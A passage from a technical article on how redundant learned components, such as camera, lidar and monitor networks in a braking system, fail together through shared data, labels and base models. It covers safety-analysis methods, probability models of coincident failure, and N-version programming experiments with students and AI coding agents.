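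Engineers can name faults in the training process more easily than faults in the trained network, so some of them analyse the process instead. *Introducing The ML FMEA*, by Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues, adapts a form of failure modes and effects analysis that manufacturers apply to each step of production. The self-driving vehicle company Torc Robotics published the method, which divides machine learning into eleven steps, from requesting data to analysing feedback on the finished model. For each step, engineers list what could go wrong and what would prevent it. If data collection takes too long, for example, the seasons may change and the model will train on outdated scenes. Engineers might prevent this by stating the required season, place and weather when they request the data.

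The team then rates each failure, usually from 1 to 10, on how severe it is, how often it occurs and how hard it is to detect, and multiplies the three ratings. A failure rated 9, 3 and 8 scores 216. The team addresses the failures with the highest scores first.

To use this method on redundant components, engineers would have to compare the two pipelines and mark the steps they share. They would also have to correct some severity ratings. The lidar team might reasonably rate a missed pedestrian as moderately severe, because the camera network should catch it. That rating is too low when the miss comes from a fault in the recorded drives, because the camera network was also trained on them.

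### Whether a checklist can lead to the root causes

The Eclipse S-CORE checklist of dependent failure initiators includes libraries, configuration data, personnel, programming languages and even a common "social-cultural context" among developers who have never worked together. It has no entry for training data, labels or base models. Engineers may extend the list, but a team that used only the existing entries could finish the analysis of the braking system without checking what data the networks were trained on.

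A newer checklist would help. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) links failures of AI systems to their causes, observable signals and possible controls. The causes it lists include label noise, changes in the data, and organisational weaknesses such as poor change control.

However, engineers probably do not need new categories. Labelling rules are a specification that two teams share, so a mistake in them counts as systematic coupling in Annex C. Two copies of a network count as components of identical type. An engineer could also use the existing entries in the Eclipse checklist by treating weights as configuration data and a base model as a reused software module.

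In *Organization of machine learning based product development as per ISO 26262* (2019), Radlak, Szczepankiewicz and colleagues from the consultancy exida filled in samples of the standard's existing documents for a lane-keeping system with two lane-detection networks that vote on the result. Their sample safety analysis concludes that the networks are not diverse enough, because they have a similar structure and the same training set and so tend to be wrong on the same inputs. Their sample report on dependent failures adds that the networks share a camera and a machine-learning framework, so a bug in a common type of network layer could affect both. It also records that the second set of labels, which was supposed to check the first, was the first set shifted by a constant distance.

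This is good evidence that the definitions of coupling are adequate. Shared data fits under systematic coupling, and where ISO 26262 excludes a performance insufficiency, engineers can use the same categories in an analysis under ISO 21448. But once they have filled in the form, they lack the evidence to reach a conclusion. The sample analysis recommends replacing one network's architecture or using a different kind of algorithm. A new architecture would still learn from the old training set, and engineers have no accepted way to estimate how many joint failures it would prevent. The copied labels raise a related problem. A document can report that two sets of labels are independent when they aren't, so someone has to compare the labels directly.

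### Whether engineers can remove or control a coupling factor

Giving two processors separate power supplies removes the coupling between them almost completely, but giving two learned components separate training sets removes much less of it. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* identifies different kinds of model and different training data as two ways to make learned components diverse. If the lidar team recorded its own drives, its model would no longer learn the accidental regularities in the camera team's data. But if the team drove the same roads in the same months, its data would probably leave out the same situations.

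Clause 7 also allows engineers to control the effects of a failure, so complete removal isn't required. One option is to add a component that isn't trained on data. In one version of their lane-keeping example, Radlak and colleagues pair a network with the Canny edge detector, a fixed calculation that finds sharp changes of brightness in an image. The detector has no training set, so it can't inherit a mistake from one.

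The braking system could use a similar check, such as a simple program that brakes for any sufficiently large cluster of lidar measurements in the car's path without trying to identify it. The program would brake for the half-hidden child, but it might also brake for a drifting plastic bag or a cloud of steam. It would also help only with things already in the way, because nobody can write equally simple rules to predict whether a person on the kerb is about to step out. As Ghanem argues for security tools, conventional methods can restore independence only for the kinds of fault they cover.

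### Whether engineers can judge the dependence that remains

Engineers have far more experience with shared wiring than with shared training data. They may also give too much weight to differences they can see. A camera and a lidar look different and work on different physical principles, so it is easy to forget that the same annotators decided what both networks should report.

However, networks are unusually easy to test together. Engineers can run both on the same million recorded scenes and count how often both miss someone, whereas they would have to wait years to see enough voltage drops. Ghanem suggests a comparison that would suit the monitor. Suppose the monitor misses 2% of the errors that engineers insert into the lists by hand, but 30% of the camera network's own errors. It would then be poor at catching the errors it exists to catch, even if its documents show no connection to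 the camera network.

Testing everything together takes a lot of data. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* describes a way to reduce the amount: experts decide which variables depend directly on one another, and engineers collect joint data only for those. This method relies on the experts choosing correctly. If they wrongly decide that the monitor and the camera network aren't directly dependent, engineers won't collect the joint data they would need to find the mistake.

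Joint tests also cover only scenes that somebody recorded and labelled correctly, and the components may share recordings and labels. Engineers therefore still have to judge whether the test scenes represent the road well enough, but they no longer have to guess how strongly two networks depend on each other, which is a harder question.

### Common cause or cascade

Imagining that the first component had been unplugged usually separates cascades from common cause failures, but this test is less reliable for learned components.

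Suppose the lidar team can't afford annotators, so it runs the camera network over the recorded drives and trains the lidar network on its outputs. This is a more extreme form of a common practice, illustrated by Radlak and colleagues' example, in which a pretrained network marks the lanes first and an annotator corrects its mistakes. If the camera network overlooks people in dark clothing, the lidar network will learn to overlook them too.

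The camera network's mistake passed to the lidar network through the training labels, in a data centre months before the failure in the car. Disconnecting the camera network in the car wouldn't help, because the lidar network would still miss the person, so by that test this isn't a cascade. But if the team had removed the camera network before training, the lidar network would have learned from other labels.

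This is best classified as a common cause failure, because the cause is already in both networks when the car encounters the person. The remedy also supports this classification, since memory protection and message checks can't stop the failure on the road and the team has to correct the labels. The classification matters in practice if the engineers need to show only freedom from interference, because they could truthfully report that neither network can interfere with the other even though one has learned the other's mistakes.

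In another design, the camera network and the monitor might share an encoder, a network that turns an image into a list of numbers called features. Designers do this to avoid processing the image twice. If the features contain no information about the child, neither component can detect her.

Whether an encoder failure is cascading, common cause or both depends on how the engineers draw the diagram. If they give the encoder its own box, its failure cascades into the two components that read its output and is also the common cause of their failures. If they draw the encoder inside the camera network, the same failure cascades from the camera network to the monitor. Independence rules out both kinds of failure, so engineers who need independence don't have to classify this one.

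A third case mixes the two mechanisms. The monitor in the braking system sees the camera image and also reads the camera network's list. Suppose the list includes a confidence score, and the camera network reports a clear road with 99% confidence. If the monitor raises no alarm, the score may have affected its output, which would be a cascade, or a gap in the base model may prevent it from recognising the child, which would be a common cause. Engineers can find out by replaying the scene with a neutral score. If the monitor now raises an alarm, they should make it rely less on the score. If it doesn't, a different base model is more likely to help.

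### Provenance records and the smallest set of shared roots

Documents contain less information about shared data and models than they could, partly because few teams record where everything came from. A provenance record stores this information as a graph, with a point for each data source, set of labelling rules, base model and finished component, and an arrow from each item to anything made with it. The roots are the items with no arrows leading to them. Engineers can follow the arrows from a root to see which components depend on it.

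They can then look for the smallest set of roots that together reach enough components to make the system fail. This is like finding minimal cut sets in a fault tree, except that the graph shows how the components were made instead of how they work in the car.

In the braking system, all three networks have to fail before a person is in danger. If the networks had nothing in common, that would take three separate root causes. But the camera and lidar networks share the recorded drives, and the camera network and the monitor share the base model, so two root causes are enough. One is enough if engineers also fine-tuned the monitor on the recorded drives, or if all three teams worked from the same written definition of a road user, even if each team had its own data.

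*The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (He and Yu, 2026) formalises this kind of count for groups of AI reviewers that vote on whether to approve an action, such as deleting a copy of a database. The count is the smallest number of root faults that together affect enough reviewers to approve the action. Discovering another common root can lower this number but never raise it, and adding reviewers can't raise it if the number of votes required stays the same. The paper's evaluation is analytical and simulated, with programmed probabilities in place of real reviewers, so it doesn't establish how often actual models would fail together.

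The count is useful mainly as a warning. It doesn't measure the probability of failure, because a root can reach a component without making it fail, so a system with a count of one may be safer in practice than another with a count of two. The count also depends on which roots the engineers include. Leaving out the written definition of a road user, for example, would improve the braking system's count without making the system safer.

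Suppliers cause the most obvious gaps in such a graph. A company that sells a base model may not disclose its training data, so two models from different companies can appear as separate roots even though they learned from the same pictures. He and Yu recommend treating unknown dependencies as shared. This rule is safe, but a car maker that followed it strictly would have to count any two undisclosed training sets as one, which might leave it with no acceptable pair of suppliers. Ghanem suggests planting "canaries" (marker examples) in public data to test whether models draw on the same sources. Records can also be wrong. The copied labels in Radlak and colleagues' example would have appeared as two roots until somebody compared them.

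Even a complete and accurate graph can't show similarities that don't come from a shared source. Suppose two teams record their own drives in different countries, write their own labelling rules and train their networks from scratch. If wheelchair users seldom cross unlit roads at night in either country, both teams will have few examples of this, and both networks may miss the same person. The graph would correctly show that the networks have no common root, so engineers would discover the joint failure only by running both networks on the same scene.

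## The probability that two components fail together

Two networks can miss the same wheelchair user even when their failures have no common root cause. Probability theory explains why this happens and how much such coincidences can raise the rate of joint failures.

### Independence, covariance and the possible range

Let P(A) be the probability that component A fails on a randomly chosen demand, P(B) the same probability for component B, and P(A and B) the probability that both fail on that demand. The failures are independent if and only if

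P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B).

Otherwise the two sides differ by an amount called the covariance:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B) + covariance.

When A has failed, B fails more often than usual if the covariance is positive and less often if it is negative. Correlation is the covariance divided by the square root of P(A) × (1 − P(A)) × P(B) × (1 − P(B)). It is 0 for independent failures and 1 for components that always fail together.

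The separate failure rates of two components put only loose bounds on how often they fail together. They can't fail together more often than the more reliable one fails, so P(A and B) is at most the smaller of P(A) and P(B). It is at least P(A) + P(B) − 1, or zero if that sum is negative, as it is for any pair reliable enough to use. Two components that each fail once in 1,000 demands could therefore fail together anywhere from never to once in 1,000 demands.

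A low correlation can also be misleading. Suppose A fails once in 1,000 demands and B once in 100, and B fails every time A does. B is then useless as a backup for A, but the correlation between their failures is only about 0.31. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (Li, 2026) studies systems that classify network traffic in several stages. It recommends certifying them on the probability of joint failure and reporting correlation only as a description.

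The rates at which pairs of components fail together don't determine how often three components all fail together. Li constructs two cases in which each component fails half the time and each pair fails together 27% of the time. All three fail together 4% of the time in one case and 27% in the other. Engineers could therefore test every pair of networks in the braking system and still not know how often the camera network, the lidar network and the monitor all fail at once.

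### Why separately developed versions fail together

Programs and trained networks normally give the same output each time they receive the same input, so for a particular pair, the only element of chance is which inputs arrive. In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) express the joint failure rate as the probability that an input encountered in use is one on which both versions fail. The same two networks can therefore have different joint failure rates on motorways and in city centres.

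Nobody knows in advance which inputs these will be. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, deal with this by treating development as random too. They define the difficulty function, θ(x), as the proportion of all the versions programmers could write to one specification that would fail on a given input x. For a network, development includes collecting data and training, so the difficulty of a street scene is the proportion of possible networks that would miss the person in it.

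Suppose two teams each produce a version without any contact. On input x, each version fails with probability θ(x), and because the teams worked separately, both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaging over the inputs that occur in use gives

P(A and B) = mean of θ² = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ.

The mean of θ is the failure rate of a single version, so its square is the probability that both versions would fail if their failures were independent. The variance measures how much difficulty differs between inputs, and it can't be negative. The two versions therefore fail independently only if every input that occurs in use is equally difficult. Otherwise they fail together more often than the product of their failure rates, even though the teams never communicated.

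Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins tossed under the same condition. Each coin lands tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, so if the coins were independent, both would land tails 25% of the time. The actual figure is the average of 0.4² and 0.6², which is 26%. Neither coin affects the other, but when one lands tails, the 0.6 condition is more likely, so the other coin is more likely to land tails too. In the same way, when one network misses a person, the scene was probably hard, so the other network is more likely to have missed the person too.

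These formulas give an average over all the pairs that the process could produce. A particular pair may fail together more or less often than this average, and may even have no failures in common. Littlewood and colleagues add that engineers can seldom estimate θ for a new program, because they would need many separately developed versions of it. Such versions are easier to obtain now than in 2001. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) obtained 48 usable versions of one program from AI coding agents. Engineers can also train a small network many times from different random starting weights.

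### A worked example

Suppose 1% of inputs are hard and each version fails on them with probability 0.5. On the other 99%, each version fails with probability 0.005. The failure rate of each version is

0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.005 = 0.00995,

or about 1%. Independence would give a joint failure rate of 0.00995², or about 0.01%. The actual rate is

0.01 × 0.5² + 0.99 × 0.005² ≈ 0.0025,

or about 0.25%, which is some 25 times higher. Hard inputs cause only half of each version's failures, but 99% of the joint failures.

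The correlation in this example is only about 0.25, but its effect depends on how reliable the components are. For two components with the same failure rate p and correlation ρ, the joint failure rate is 1 + ρ(1 − p)/p times what it would be if they failed independently. The table shows how quickly this multiplier grows as p falls, with the correlation held at 0.25.

| Failure rate of each component | Joint rate if independent | Joint rate at correlation 0.25 | Ratio |
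|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 390 | about 26 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | about 1 in 4,000 | about 250 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 million | about 1 in 40,000 | about 2,500 |

At a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 for each component, an engineer who multiplied the two rates would underestimate joint failures by a factor of about 2,500. The second component would still help, but joint failures would be only four times rarer than failures of one component, rather than 10,000 times rarer as they would be if the components failed independently.

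The correlation can change as components improve. Suppose both teams retrain their networks and eliminate every failure on the easy inputs. Each network's failure rate falls by half, to 0.5%, but the joint rate barely changes, because almost all joint failures were on hard inputs. The correlation rises to about 0.5. If the teams instead halve the failure probability only on hard inputs, each network's failure rate falls by just a quarter, but the joint rate falls by almost three quarters. A team that judges its work by its own network's failure rate would choose the first improvement, even though the second prevents far more joint failures.

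### What more versions can do

Adding versions also helps less than it would if they failed independently. Eckhardt and Lee calculate the effect for systems that follow the majority of their versions. They assume a distribution of difficulty in which a single version fails on about 2 in 10,000 inputs and no input causes more than 10% of possible versions to fail. To bring its failure rate below one in a billion, a system would need five versions if failures were independent, but 17 under the assumed distribution.

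Adding versions makes a majority vote more likely to fail on inputs that most versions get wrong. If 60% of possible versions fail on an input, a single version fails with probability 0.6, a majority of three with probability 0.65, and a majority of five with probability 0.68. The half-hidden child could be such an input. Most networks trained on the incomplete labels might miss her, and a majority vote among them would then usually miss her too. A system that brakes when *any* version reports a person doesn't have this problem, but it produces more false alarms.

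### Two different development processes

So far, both versions have come from the same development process. Littlewood and Miller, in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989), extend the theory to versions from different processes, such as teams that must use different programming languages or testing methods. Each process has its own difficulty function, and

P(A and B) = mean of θ_A × mean of θ_B + covariance of θ_A and θ_B.

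The covariance is positive if inputs that are hard for one process tend to be hard for the other, and negative if they tend to be easy for the other. If it is negative, the versions fail together less often than independent versions would.

Suppose each version in the worked example still has its own hard 1% of inputs, but no input is hard for both. The joint failure rate falls to about 0.0075%, which is 34 times lower than when the hard inputs were the same, but only a quarter lower than if the versions failed independently. The further reduction is small because the joint rate under independence is the product of two small rates, which is already close to zero.

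A mixed pair's joint failure rate, the mean of θ_A × θ_B, is also never higher than the average of the rates for a pair from process A and a pair from process B, because (θ_A − θ_B)² can't be negative. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* therefore describes Eckhardt and Lee's result as the worst case when the covariance isn't negative.

The more different process isn't always the better choice. Littlewood and colleagues point out that if process B produces much less reliable versions than process A, a pair with one version from each can fail together more often than two versions from A. They also show that using different processes doesn't always improve a system that follows the majority of three versions.

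They also doubt that anyone could justify assuming a negative covariance in a real project. One experiment gives a negative value, but it tested methods of deliberately planting errors in programs, and they call the case contrived. They have similar doubts about components that use different physical principles, such as a camera and a lidar, because the different principles reduce the correlation between the sensors' physical failures but don't ensure that mistakes in processing the measurements are independent.

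### Adding shared data or a shared model

Eckhardt and Lee assume that two versions share only the task and the development process. Salako's thesis extends both models to versions whose developments depend on each other. For neural networks, the simplest case is two networks trained on the same data set from different random starting weights.

Let θ_D(x) be the probability that a network trained on data set D fails on input x. If both networks learn from D, they both fail on x with probability θ_D(x)². Averaging over the data sets a team might have collected, and then over inputs, gives

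P(A and B) = (mean difficulty)² + variance between inputs + average variance between data sets.

The extra term is zero only if it makes no difference which data set the team happened to collect.

Suppose that half of all possible data sets contain enough examples of wheelchair users at night, and that networks trained on them miss such a person 1% of the time. Networks trained on the other data sets miss the person 90% of the time. Two networks trained on the same data set both miss the person about 41% of the time. Collecting the data sets separately roughly halves this, to 21%, because one team may have examples that the other lacks. Joint failures are still common because half of all data sets have too few examples.

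To measure the effect of a shared base model, engineers have to separate failures on inputs that are hard for every model from failures that arise because two components share a model. Li did this for two network security tasks, in which a language model identified the type of attack in a piece of traffic and the variant of that attack. Li compared the errors when one model did both tasks, when different models did them, and after shuffling the pairing of samples. Using one model for both tasks did not materially increase the covariance of the errors compared with using different models, so Li attributes the dependence to samples that were hard for every model.

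This is weak evidence about the braking system's camera network and monitor because it comes from six language models, each fine-tuned separately for each network-traffic task. Engineers could still apply the method by pairing the camera network with monitors built on different base models and checking whether joint misses become rarer.

Such a study also needs suitable labels. Li's earlier version of the experiment gave an average correlation of 0.78, but the second task's labels turned out to be the first task's labels renamed in all 20,958 samples checked. With a separate second task, the average fell to 0.30.

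### The beta factor and beta-binomial models

Engineers who need a figure for joint failures in hardware usually rely on a simpler model, based on the beta factor, β. It treats a fraction β of each component's failures as common to all the redundant components and the rest as independent. For two components with failure probability p, this gives approximately

P(A and B) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)².

When p is small, the first term dominates, so β is roughly the probability that the second component fails given that the first has failed. Fitting the formula to the worked example gives a β of about 0.25. This nearly equals the correlation, as expected for components with equal and low failure rates.

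According to Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat, the beta factor became the de facto model because IEC 61508, the industrial standard from which ISO adapted ISO 26262, covers it. An informative annex to Part 6 of IEC 61508 describes a method for quantifying the effect of "hardware-related" common cause failures. Analysts answer a checklist about the design, add up the scores and convert the total into a value of β.

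A related checklist, *Appendix 10. Scoring Criteria for BETAPLUS Common Cause Model*, gives points for separating signal cables and putting channels on separate circuit boards, and more points for using separate racks or rooms. It also gives points for diverse technologies, such as one electronic and one pneumatic channel. *BETAPLUS CCF Model, Scoring Criteria* includes a question about whether separate people developed the channels from separate requirements without communicating. The camera and lidar in the braking system would score well for their hardware. Engineers could disagree about how to answer the development question, because the separate teams used the same labelling rules.

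There is no established checklist for estimating β from what learned components share. Building one would require knowing how much β falls when, for example, two networks have different training sets but the same labelling rules. Even a measured value may not remain valid. In the worked example, β rises from about 0.25 to about 0.5 when both teams eliminate the failures on easy inputs, even though the networks share nothing new. β also changes if the car encounters hard inputs more often. A value from one pair of networks is therefore a poor guide to another pair, or to the same pair after retraining.

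The beta factor model is also crude for more than two components, because it assumes that a common cause defeats all of them. Nicola and Goyal (1990), in *Modeling of correlated failures and community error recovery in multiversion software*, proposed the beta-binomial model for separately developed programs. In spite of its name, it has no connection with the beta factor. It assumes that the difficulty of inputs follows a beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, a and b. The failure rate of each version is then a/(a + b), the correlation between any two versions is 1/(a + b + 1), and the probability that three versions all fail is

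a/(a + b) × (a + 1)/(a + b + 1) × (a + 2)/(a + b + 2).

In the worked example, a is about 0.03 and b is about 3.03. Both models can match the failure rates of one version and of a pair, so it takes a third version to show how they differ.

| Method | Probability that three versions all fail |
|---|---|
| Independence | about 0.0001% |
| Beta-binomial model | about 0.10% |
| Exact calculation from the difficulty function | about 0.125% |
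| Beta factor model | about 0.25% |

Adding the third version halves the joint failure rate, but the beta factor model predicts almost no reduction. The beta-binomial model is closer but slightly underestimates the rate. Engineers with data only on pairs couldn't tell which figure was right, because distributions of difficulty that give the same joint failure rate for pairs can give different rates for three versions.

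### How much testing a small joint failure rate needs

Engineers can avoid all these models by running both components on the same inputs and counting joint failures. The difficulty is the number of trials. If the joint failure rate is q, the probability of seeing no joint failure in n independent trials is (1 − q)^n. To support a claim that the rate is below q at 95% confidence, this probability must be no more than 5%, which requires

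n ≈ 3/q.

To support a claim that two components fail together in fewer than 1 in 10 million trials, a team needs about 30 million trials without a joint failure. If one joint failure occurs, the team needs about 47 million trials in total. If each trial is an encounter with a person in the road, a fleet of test cars that had 5,000 encounters a day would need more than 16 years to complete 30 million trials.

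Less demanding claims can be tested in practice. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that 99% confidence in a failure rate no higher than 1 in 10,000 takes about 46,000 trials without failure, and report that engineers completed such a test for the main protection software at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. A better statistical method would not much reduce the number of trials needed for the most demanding claims, because Li proves that any valid method needs a number of trials roughly proportional to 1/q just to detect that two components ever fail together.

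The trials must also be independent and resemble actual use. A camera that records 30 frames a second produces 30 million frames in under 12 days of continuous driving, but consecutive frames are nearly identical, so they amount to far fewer independent trials. Test drives in dry weather provide little evidence about joint failures in snow.

Earlier trials may no longer count as evidence once either component changes. Littlewood and colleagues argue that the cautious course after correcting a program is to treat it as new and count only the trials since the correction, because a correction can introduce a worse fault. Retraining can change a network's behaviour on any input, so the same caution would mean restarting the count with every new release.

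ISO 21448 has a similar limitation. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) examines the standard's example of road-test targets for unwanted emergency braking. The calculation uses a Poisson model, which assumes that these events are independent and occur at a constant average rate. For highly automated vehicles, the same approach requires infeasible driving distances. The paper reviews ways to reduce the distance and identifies none that could fully replace road testing.

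Engineers can learn more from a limited number of trials by testing different classes of input separately, such as people at dusk or people partly behind cars. In the worked example, a few hundred trials on hard inputs would show that both versions fail on about a quarter of them. Engineers can also multiply the two versions' failure rates within each class, weight each product by how often the class occurs, and add up the results. Littlewood and colleagues suggest that a regulator could use this total as a lower limit on the joint failure rate that developers may claim. The total is usually lower than the actual joint failure rate because difficulty also varies within a class. A high total is therefore a good reason to reject a developer's claim, but a low one doesn't prove that the system is safe.

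### Where positive dependence helps

Positive dependence harms redundant systems, which engineers call parallel arrangements. In a series arrangement, every component has to work and a single failure is fatal, as when one network finds people in an image and another predicts where they will walk. The probability that a two-component series fails is

P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B).

If each component's failure rate stays the same, a series system fails less often when its components fail together more often, because two failures on the same occasion cause only one system failure.

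Li calculates the effect of correlation for two components that each fail 5% of the time, with a correlation of 0.298 between their failures. Compared with independent failures, the probability that at least one fails, which causes a series system to fail, drops from 9.75% to about 8.3%, a reduction of 15%. But the probability that both fail, which causes a parallel system to fail, rises from 0.25% to about 1.67%, which is 6.7 times as high.

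The same components can be in parallel for one failure and in series for another. The airbag's two firing circuits are in parallel for unwanted deployment, so positive dependence makes it more likely. They are in series for a needed deployment, so positive dependence makes a blocked airbag less likely. Engineers therefore have to specify the failure before they can decide whether a correlation is harmful.

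### Failing together and giving the same wrong answer

Two components can fail on the same input and still give different answers. If one network reports a cyclist as a lamp post and the other reports the cyclist as a parked car, both are wrong, but a comparator that checks whether their outputs match will detect a problem. It misses the problem only if the wrong answers agree:

P(undetected joint failure) = P(A and B) × P(same wrong answer, given that both fail).

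In the worked example, both versions fail on about 0.25% of inputs. If their wrong answers match in a fifth of those cases, the comparator misses a joint failure on 0.05% of inputs and detects one on 0.20%. It also raises an alarm on the 1.5% of inputs where only one version fails.

The chance that two wrong answers match depends heavily on what the components output. With many possible answers, two unrelated mistakes seldom match, but two networks that learned from the same wrong label may well give the same wrong answer. If the only possible answers are "person" and "no person", two wrong answers always match. Errors also match when the camera and lidar networks both leave the half-hidden child off their lists. In a majority vote among three components, two identical wrong answers outvote a correct one.

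Eckhardt and Lee count both matching and differing errors as failures. They had in mind critical functions such as flight control, where they assumed that no other system could take over and no safe state was available. A comparator is more useful in a car that can stop safely, because the car can brake when the outputs disagree. If an automated vehicle has to keep moving through traffic, a disagreement shows that at least one output is wrong, but not which one or whether both are.

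## Experiments on whether different programs and models fail together

Theory predicts that separately developed components will fail together more often than if their failures were independent, because some inputs are harder than others. It can't predict how much more often. Researchers have measured this in programs since the 1980s, but in AI language models only in the past few years.

### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

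In N-version programming, separate teams write versions of a program from the same specification. A computer runs every version on each input and uses the majority answer. Two-version systems were in service by the mid-1980s. The Airbus A310 ran two different programs for its slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed too much. Swedish State Railways ran two programs to control signals around Gothenburg, and the signals turned red if the programs disagreed.

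Some supporters of multi-version programming argued that each version could be less reliable than a single program would have to be, and even that a project could order versions by mail from hobbyists. These arguments assumed that the versions would fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested that assumption.

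Knight and Leveson asked 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, to each write a Pascal program for part of a simplified anti-missile system. The program reads a set of radar points, checks fifteen conditions, most of them geometric, and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The students could consult any reference book but could not discuss the work with each other. Each program then had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson drew a different set for each program because a single set might have filtered out the mistakes the programs had in common.

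They ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared each program's 241 outputs per input with those of a heavily tested reference program, counting any difference as a failure. Twenty-three programs gave the right outputs on more than 99.9% of inputs, and six of those never failed. Two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If the failures had been independent, this would have happened on about 126 inputs, a figure derived from the paper's test statistic. On two inputs, eight programs failed together.

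Having the programs written at different universities did little to prevent joint failures. One Virginia program failed on 323 of the million inputs, and one Irvine program failed on all 323 of them. The Irvine program failed on only 936 inputs in total, so if the two had failed independently, the expected number of joint failures would have been less than one.

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults in the programs, and about half of them involved more than one program. For example, several students tested whether three points lie on a straight line by calculating the angle between them. The points are in line if the angle is 0° or 180°, but more than one student checked for only one of these angles. One program with this mistake failed 231 times because of it, and another failed 37 times, always on inputs where the first also failed.

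However, the same mistake doesn't always produce joint failures. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases because computers round numbers. The mistake caused between 71 and 206 failures in each program, but more than one program failed on the same input only eight times. An engineer who finds the same fault in two programs therefore still has to run them to learn how often it makes both fail on the same input.

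Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, and that compilers and tests may catch mistakes unique to one program more easily than mistakes shared by several. If so, failures could become more dependent as programs improve, just as removing the failures on easy inputs raises the correlation between two networks.

Supporters of N-version programming disputed the experiment, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* responds that some critics misstated what Knight and Leveson did. The original paper acknowledges limits on how far its result extends. The experiment covered one problem, the programs were 327 to 1,004 lines long, and most of the programmers had little professional experience, though the most experienced real-time programmer also made several of the common mistakes. The paper concludes that an N-version system may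 be less reliable than the assumption of independent failures predicts, but not that extra versions are useless.

A million inputs are also too few to measure failure rates as low as life-critical systems require. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at such low rates.

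### The same experiment with AI coding agents

Forty years later, Ron and colleagues repeated the experiment with AI coding agents, which are language models with tools for writing, running and correcting code. They kept the original specification, the requirement to pass 200 tests and the million random inputs, but replaced the students with 69 combinations of agent software, language model and programming language. Forty-eight combinations produced programs that passed the 200 tests. Of the others, twelve never produced the required program, five produced programs that crashed immediately, and four produced programs that gave a wrong output.

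The table compares the number of inputs on which at least two programs failed with the number that independence predicts.

| Group of programs | Programs | Joint failures if independent | Joint failures observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, Pascal (1986) | 27 | about 126 | 1,255 |
| AI agents, all languages | 48 | 115.36 | 429 |
| AI agents, Python only | 18 | 23.97 | 419 |
| AI agents, Rust only | 17 | 4.91 | 419 |
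| AI agents, Pascal only | 13 | 2.70 | 419 |

Across all agents, the observed number of joint failures is 3.7 times what independence predicts, compared with ten times for the students. The lower ratio is weak evidence of an improvement, because one very poor program failed 10,469 times and alone accounts for about 85 of the 115 predicted joint failures. The separate figures for Rust and Pascal show much stronger dependence.

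The number 419 appears for all three languages because many programs failed on exactly the same inputs. Ron and colleagues compared programs in different languages and found 146 pairs in which both programs failed at least once. In 81 of these pairs, both programs failed on the same set of inputs.

Most of the failing programs contained the same geometry mistake. Two of the fifteen conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points. When the points form a long, thin triangle, that circle is much larger than the smallest one that contains them, so the program can report that the points don't fit when they do. The mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from several vendors' agents. Changing the language couldn't prevent it because the error was in the geometry. Only the programs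 from OpenAI's Codex agent had no failures.

Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification. This explanation fits a smaller group of failures, where the specification doesn't make clear which of two related angles to compare with a threshold. It fits the circle mistake less well, because the specified test is whether the circle can contain the points, and the agents worked out the answer incorrectly.

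### Why the average gain from voting is misleading

Ron and colleagues then simulated a majority vote for every possible group of three programs. The mean number of failures fell by about two thirds, from 387.44 for a single program to 130.99 for a group of three. They regard this as strong evidence that the technique is useful. Of the 17,296 groups, 11,844 never failed and the other 5,452 failed on at least one input.

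Much of this reduction comes from the program with 10,469 failures. Without it, the mean for a single program is only about 173 failures. Voting works very well against one bad program because two better ones outvote it, but a project could also remove it with a little more testing. A thousand random tests would almost certainly expose a program that fails on 1% of inputs.

Voting was much less effective against the common mistake. The published figures fit a simple pattern in which 18 of the 48 programs fail on the same 419 inputs. There are 5,406 groups of three that contain at least two of those 18, and in each of them the wrong programs win the vote on all 419 inputs. This pattern would give a mean of 130.96 failures per group of three, almost exactly the reported 130.99. If the worst program is left out of the groups as well as the single-program mean, the estimated mean for a group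 of three is about 123 failures, less than a third below the mean of about 173 for a single program.

A designer who picks one of the 48 programs at random has a 56% chance of getting one with no observed failures. Picking three at random and having them vote raises this to 68%, a much smaller improvement than the designer would expect if the programs failed independently.

More testing might have achieved more than voting. A program that fails on 419 inputs in a million has a 92% chance of passing 200 random tests but less than a 2% chance of passing 10,000. Ron and colleagues could run that many tests because they had a reference program that gave the correct answers, which few real projects have.

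The experiment covers one small task, and each combination of agent, model and language produced only one program. Ron and colleagues also note that the models' training texts overlap and that some models are related. The specification has been public for decades, so the models may have seen it in training.

### How much of the expected gain voting delivers

In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) gave twelve language models 224 problems from programming contests, using five programming languages and three styles of prompt. They left out problems that nearly every program solved or nearly every program failed, because these reveal little about whether programs fail on different occasions. They also discarded programs that failed any of three basic tests.

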